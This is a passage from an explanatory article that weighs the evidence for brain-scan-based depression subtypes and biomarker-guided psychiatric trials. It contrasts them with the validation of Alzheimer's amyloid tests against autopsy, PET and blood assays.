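A reference standard does not require natural gaps between groups of patients. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure by a cut-off on a continuous scale and move the cut-off when trial results justify it. Dinga and colleagues argue that psychiatrists would do better to keep the two connection scores than to turn them into subtypes. With subtypes, a slight shift in a patient's scores across a boundary could lower the predicted chance of benefiting from magnetic stimulation from 80% to 20%.

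The measurement needs evidence from outside the data that produced it. The same patient should get the same result on another day, which Drysdale and colleagues checked in 50 people. A rule developed in one set of hospitals should work unchanged in others, with different scanners and a different team. The subtype should also predict who benefits from a treatment, which researchers can test only with a comparison group.

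Other teams have found different numbers of subtypes. Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach*, found three among 67 patients. A Chinese team found two among 1,148, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The teams used different measurements, so their counts don't have to match, but a developer who wanted to use subtypes as labels would have to choose one team's set.

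### Six subtypes, and a drug for one group

Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed their study, *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, with Dinga's criticisms in mind. The study included 801 patients, 95% of whom were not taking medication. It used 41 measurements, rather than tens of thousands of connections, from six brain circuits that earlier research had linked to depression and anxiety. Some were taken at rest and others during tasks, such as looking at faces or holding back a response. Each measurement was expressed as its distance from the average in healthy people.

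They chose six groups and compared the real data with data drawn from a single smooth distribution with no separate groups. This time the real data clustered better (P = 0.016), but the groups still overlap a great deal. The silhouette, the statistic they used, compares each patient's distance from members of the same group with the distance from the nearest other group. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and 0 for patients on a border. The average was 0.065, so if the typical distance to the nearest other group were 100, the distance to a patient's own group would be about 93.5.

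The groups were also modestly stable, though Tozzi and colleagues call their stability good. When they repeatedly left out a fifth of the patients and clustered the rest, the new groups scored 0.35 for agreement with the original ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

They also ran their tests on sets of resting measurements from three earlier subtype studies. None of the three formed clusters more clearly than the smooth cloud did, nor did their own measurements without the tasks. Together with the Dutch result, this makes it doubtful that resting scans alone divide depressed patients into distinct groups.

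As an outside check, the researchers compared how ill each subtype still was after 250 of the patients had completed randomised treatment trials. Patients with an overactive cognitive control circuit, which people use to hold back automatic responses, did better on the antidepressant venlafaxine than other patients, with 64% responding. Another subtype did better with a behavioural therapy, and a third did worse with it. These three findings come from as many as 30 combinations of subtype and treatment, of which one or two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The study also compared subtypes on the same treatment, so it does not show that a patient with an overactive circuit would do better on venlafaxine than on another drug. Tozzi and colleagues call for studies that assign treatment by subtype from the start.

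Some of the same researchers, at Stanford, have begun to do this for patients whose cognitive control circuit is underactive and who do poorly on tests of attention and self-control. About 39% of these patients reached remission on standard antidepressants, compared with 48% of other patients, according to Freethink's *Newly identified type of depression affects 27% of patients*. *A Stratified Precision Medicine Trial Targeting Selective Mechanisms of Alpha 2A Agonism* (Williams, Hack and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of guanfacine, a blood pressure drug that acts on the front of the brain, in such patients. Of the 17 who completed treatment, 13 responded and 11 reached remission.

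With only 17 participants, the remission rate is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. All of them knew they were getting the drug, and there was no comparison group, so part of the improvement could be due to expectation or natural recovery. The circuit became more active as symptoms eased, which fits the theory, but recovery itself might have caused the increase.

The definition of the "cognitive" subtype has also changed. Williams and colleagues report that it covers 27% of depressed patients, but among Tozzi's six groups, the one with an underactive cognitive control circuit had 15 members out of 801, or 2%. The trial therefore tested a subtype defined by cut-offs on a circuit and some cognitive tests, and a success would provide little evidence about the six groups from the clustering.

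A better trial started in March 2026, with a planned 162 participants, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *ACE-D Aim 3 Clinical Cognitive Trial to Enhance Translation in Depression*. Everyone will take the antidepressant sertraline and be randomly assigned to add either guanfacine or a placebo. The researchers are enrolling one patient without the cognitive signature for every two who have it, so they can see whether guanfacine helps those with the signature more. But only about 50 people without the signature will be split between the two treatments, so the researchers could easily miss a moderate difference. Syfrah, which reproduces the trial's registration, lists 2029 for the last visit and a PHQ-9 score of 5 or less as the main outcome, so even a positive result would support the signature only against a questionnaire.

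### Alzheimer's disease: from autopsy to blood test

Alzheimer's disease began as a psychiatric diagnosis tied to brain lesions. In 1906 the psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described deposits in the brain of a woman who had died with dementia. They were plaques, made of the protein amyloid, and tangles, made of the protein tau. Doctors could not see either in a living patient, so they diagnosed the disease from symptoms, much as psychiatrists diagnose depression. Unlike with depression, a pathologist could check the diagnosis after death.

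Beach, Monsell and colleagues compared doctors' diagnoses with autopsy findings in patients from specialist American centres in *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease* (2012). The doctors' sensitivity was 71% to 87% and their specificity 44% to 71%, depending on how strictly the study defined the clinical diagnosis and the autopsy finding. Nobody can calculate such figures for depression, because no one knows what to look for at autopsy.

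Autopsies then made it possible to validate a test for the living. In an amyloid PET scan, a doctor injects a radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques and shows up on the image. *Cerebral PET with florbetapir compared with neuropathology at autopsy* (Clark, Pontecorvo and colleagues, 2012) reports scans of people near the end of life who had agreed to an autopsy. Of the 59 who died within two years of the scan, 39 had moderate or frequent plaques. The scan was positive in 36 of those 39 and negative in all 20 of the others.

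PET scans are expensive, and the main alternative is a spinal tap. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease, Fujirebio's Lumipulse, which measures the ratio of a form of tau to a form of amyloid in plasma. The company tested samples from 499 people with cognitive impairment and compared the results with PET scans or spinal fluid tests. Amyloid was present in 91.7% of the people with a positive result and absent in 97.3% of those with a negative one. These percentages exclude the just under 20% of people whose results were indeterminate. That share is smaller than the 68% who got no result in the main Canvas Dx trial.

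The figures also come from people who already had symptoms. Amyloid is less common in people without symptoms, so a larger share of their positive results would be wrong.

Each newer test for Alzheimer's disease has been compared with an older one, and its error has been measured. If a blood test matches the scan for 94% of people, the scan matches the autopsy for 95%, and the errors are unrelated, the blood test will match the autopsy for about 90%. A developer who trains a model on blood results can therefore estimate how often the labels disagree with the autopsy. A developer of a depression model has only interviews to use as a reference, and can only compare one interview with another.

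### When the treatment depends on the label

For years a wrong diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease made little difference to treatment, because the available drugs only eased symptoms, but it did damage research. Salloway, Sperling and colleagues report in *Two Phase 3 Trials of Bapineuzumab in Mild-to-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease* (2014) that the drug, an antibody against amyloid, did not help patients. Among the participants who had a PET scan and did not carry the main risk gene, 36% had no build-up of amyloid for the drug to remove. Later trials required proof of amyloid at enrolment.

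*Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result from a trial that randomised 1,795 people with mild symptoms and confirmed amyloid to the antibody lecanemab or a placebo. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. The benefit is small, and 12.6% of treated patients had swelling or fluid in the brain, compared with 1.7% on placebo. Under the American labels for lecanemab and a similar drug, donanemab, doctors should confirm amyloid before starting treatment.

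Patients now need a positive amyloid test to receive anti-amyloid drugs. A false positive exposes someone to the risk of brain swelling with no benefit, and a false negative keeps an eligible patient from getting the drug. Oestrogen receptor tests guide treatment in breast cancer in the same way, but no brain measurement does so in depression.

Removing amyloid in the trial slowed the decline by about a quarter, which is evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease. But most of the decline remains unexplained, and many older patients also have other damage, such as diseased blood vessels. Even a perfect amyloid label would not fully explain why a particular person is losing their memory.

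### Amyloid without symptoms

Amyloid is common in people with normal cognition, and experts disagree about whether those people have Alzheimer's disease. *Prevalence of Cerebral Amyloid Pathology in Persons Without Dementia* (Jansen, Ossenkoppele and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies and estimated that 10% of cognitively normal 50-year-olds and 44% of cognitively normal 90-year-olds have amyloid.

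*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (2024), by Jack, Andrews and colleagues in an Alzheimer's Association working group, defines the disease biologically. One abnormal result on a sufficiently accurate amyloid or tau test from a specified list is enough for the diagnosis, and symptoms only determine the stage. The group compares this to cancer, which doctors can diagnose and treat before the patient has symptoms. It nevertheless advises against routine testing of people without symptoms.

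In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024), the International Working Group, another panel of specialists, reserves the diagnosis for people who have both the biology and typical symptoms. It describes most symptom-free people with positive tests as at risk. One exception is people almost certain to become ill, such as carriers of certain inherited mutations.

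Their strongest evidence is that many people with amyloid never develop dementia. In *Estimation of lifetime risks of Alzheimer's disease dementia*, Brookmeyer and Abdalla (2018) estimated that a 65-year-old woman with amyloid but no other sign of the disease has a 29.3% chance of developing Alzheimer's dementia in her lifetime. For a 90-year-old woman, the chance is 8.4%. Telling the 90-year-old that she has Alzheimer's disease would frighten her about a dementia she will probably never develop.

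Treatment trials have not settled the question. In the A4 trial, which Sperling, Donohue and colleagues reported in 2023, the antibody solanezumab did not slow cognitive decline in symptom-free people with amyloid. But solanezumab does not clear plaques as newer drugs do, so a trial of a newer drug would be a better test.

Even if a blood test detects amyloid perfectly, its accuracy as a test for Alzheimer's disease depends on how the disease is defined. Suppose that 230 of 1,000 people aged 70 have amyloid, and 30 of the 230 have symptoms. Under the Alzheimer's Association's criteria, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. Under the rival criteria, only the 30 with symptoms have the disease. The test's sensitivity is still 100%, but its specificity is 79%, and only 13% of its positive results are correct. More blood samples, scans or autopsies cannot show which figures are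 right, because the two panels disagree about what "Alzheimer's disease" should mean.

### Biomarker-guided trials

In September 2026 the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ACNP), a society of researchers who study the brain and drugs that act on it, published a plan for using biomarkers in psychiatric drug trials. The plan's contributors include university researchers, drug companies, the National Institute of Mental Health and members of the FDA's neuroscience office (Kuntz, 2026, *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials*). They believe psychiatry can follow the example of cancer medicine and neurology, including work on Alzheimer's disease.

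They mainly argue that psychiatry already has plenty of promising biological signals but lacks the means to validate them. They want researchers to agree on what each biomarker is for, collect and analyse data in the same way everywhere, and share results with companies, including negative ones. They recommend testing promising biomarkers in existing large data sets before paying for a new trial. They also point out that a company can use a biomarker in a trial without first taking it through a long FDA approval process.

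The plan leaves routine care for later. Sahib Khalsa, the plan's first author, told Kuntz that a clinician should ask whether knowing the result would lead to a different and better decision.

One objection to focusing on validation is that it underrates how hard it is to find a real signal. The four subtypes looked promising, with correlations above 0.9 and a result in 124 treated patients, until a test with shuffled data cast doubt on them. If many of the other candidates are like that, better validation will mostly produce a list of failures, which would be useful but would not produce a treatment. The ACNP group also recommends small, focused studies of blood tests, brain waves and wearable devices, but small samples are what inflated the accuracy figures in neuroimaging. Testing in large data sets and publishing the failures should reduce this problem if researchers do both.

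Recent trials suggest that the last step is hard. Zhukovsky, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder*, followed much of the plan. They built predictors from an earlier trial, then randomised new patients to a drug that matched or did not match their brain and behaviour markers. The response rate was 61.5% in matched patients and 66.7% in mismatched patients. With 47 patients, the trial could have missed a real benefit, but there was no hint of one. Hedrih (2026), in *A large trial of genotype-guided antidepressant prescribing finds no early benefit*, reports that choosing antidepressants by patients' genes gave no benefit at three months in another trial, although more patients were in remission at six.

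The biomarkers may also turn out to be unnecessary. In *AI and Resolving the Heterogeneity of Psychiatric Disease Taxonomy* (2026), Joseph Geraci, whose company NetraMark analyses trials for drug makers, expects that well-chosen questions could one day replace genetic tests and MRI. Such questions would be far cheaper, and the evidence would again be patients' own reports.

### Biomarkers in a future DSM

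The American Psychiatric Association's roadmap goes further and would eventually move diagnoses towards biological categories. Kas (2025) makes the usual argument for this in *The Precision Psychiatry Roadmap*, in support of a similar European project. Doctors measure biology to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis and to choose treatment for colon cancer, while psychiatric treatments work for only a small proportion of the patients in each diagnostic category, probably because those patients differ biologically.

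Researchers usually judge biomarkers against DSM diagnoses, so a marker that cuts across the diagnoses looks like a bad one. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* calls this a catch-22. In Drysdale's data, 39 patients had generalised anxiety disorder but did not meet the criteria for depression, and the scan model assigned 27 of them to one of the depression subtypes. Scored against the DSM, those are 27 errors, but they could equally be a sign that the DSM separates people who share an illness, and we cannot determine which from the scan. Womer, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning*, propose finding subtypes across schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression before training any classifier. This avoids the DSM labels but brings back the problem of clusters that may not exist.

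Alzheimer's researchers could avoid this circularity because they had plaques and tangles to start from. Psychiatry has no equivalent, and Nestorovic and Baldwin (2025), in *Becoming More Precise in Psychiatry*, warn that encouraging early signs on the European roadmap don't mean its goal has been reached.

A biological category would also need a rule for people whose biology and symptoms disagree. In Alzheimer's disease, some people have amyloid but no symptoms. In depression, the harder cases would be people who have symptoms but lack the marker. A category that required inflammation, for example, would exclude more than half of the people who now have a depression diagnosis. Clinicians use diagnoses to claim payment from insurers, as Kas notes, and an insurer could refuse to pay for a severely depressed man's treatment because his blood test was normal. The first stage of the association's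 plan avoids that risk by recording the marker without requiring it.

*Imaging the Future of Major Depression* describes a less ambitious alternative to building a new classification. Researchers could look for scans that predict whether a patient will do better with medication or psychotherapy, and treat the biology those scans pick up as the biology that matters. A clinic could use such a scan without anyone deciding how many kinds of depression there are. The drawback is that the label would depend on the treatments available at the time, so researchers would have to test it again whenever a new treatment was introduced.
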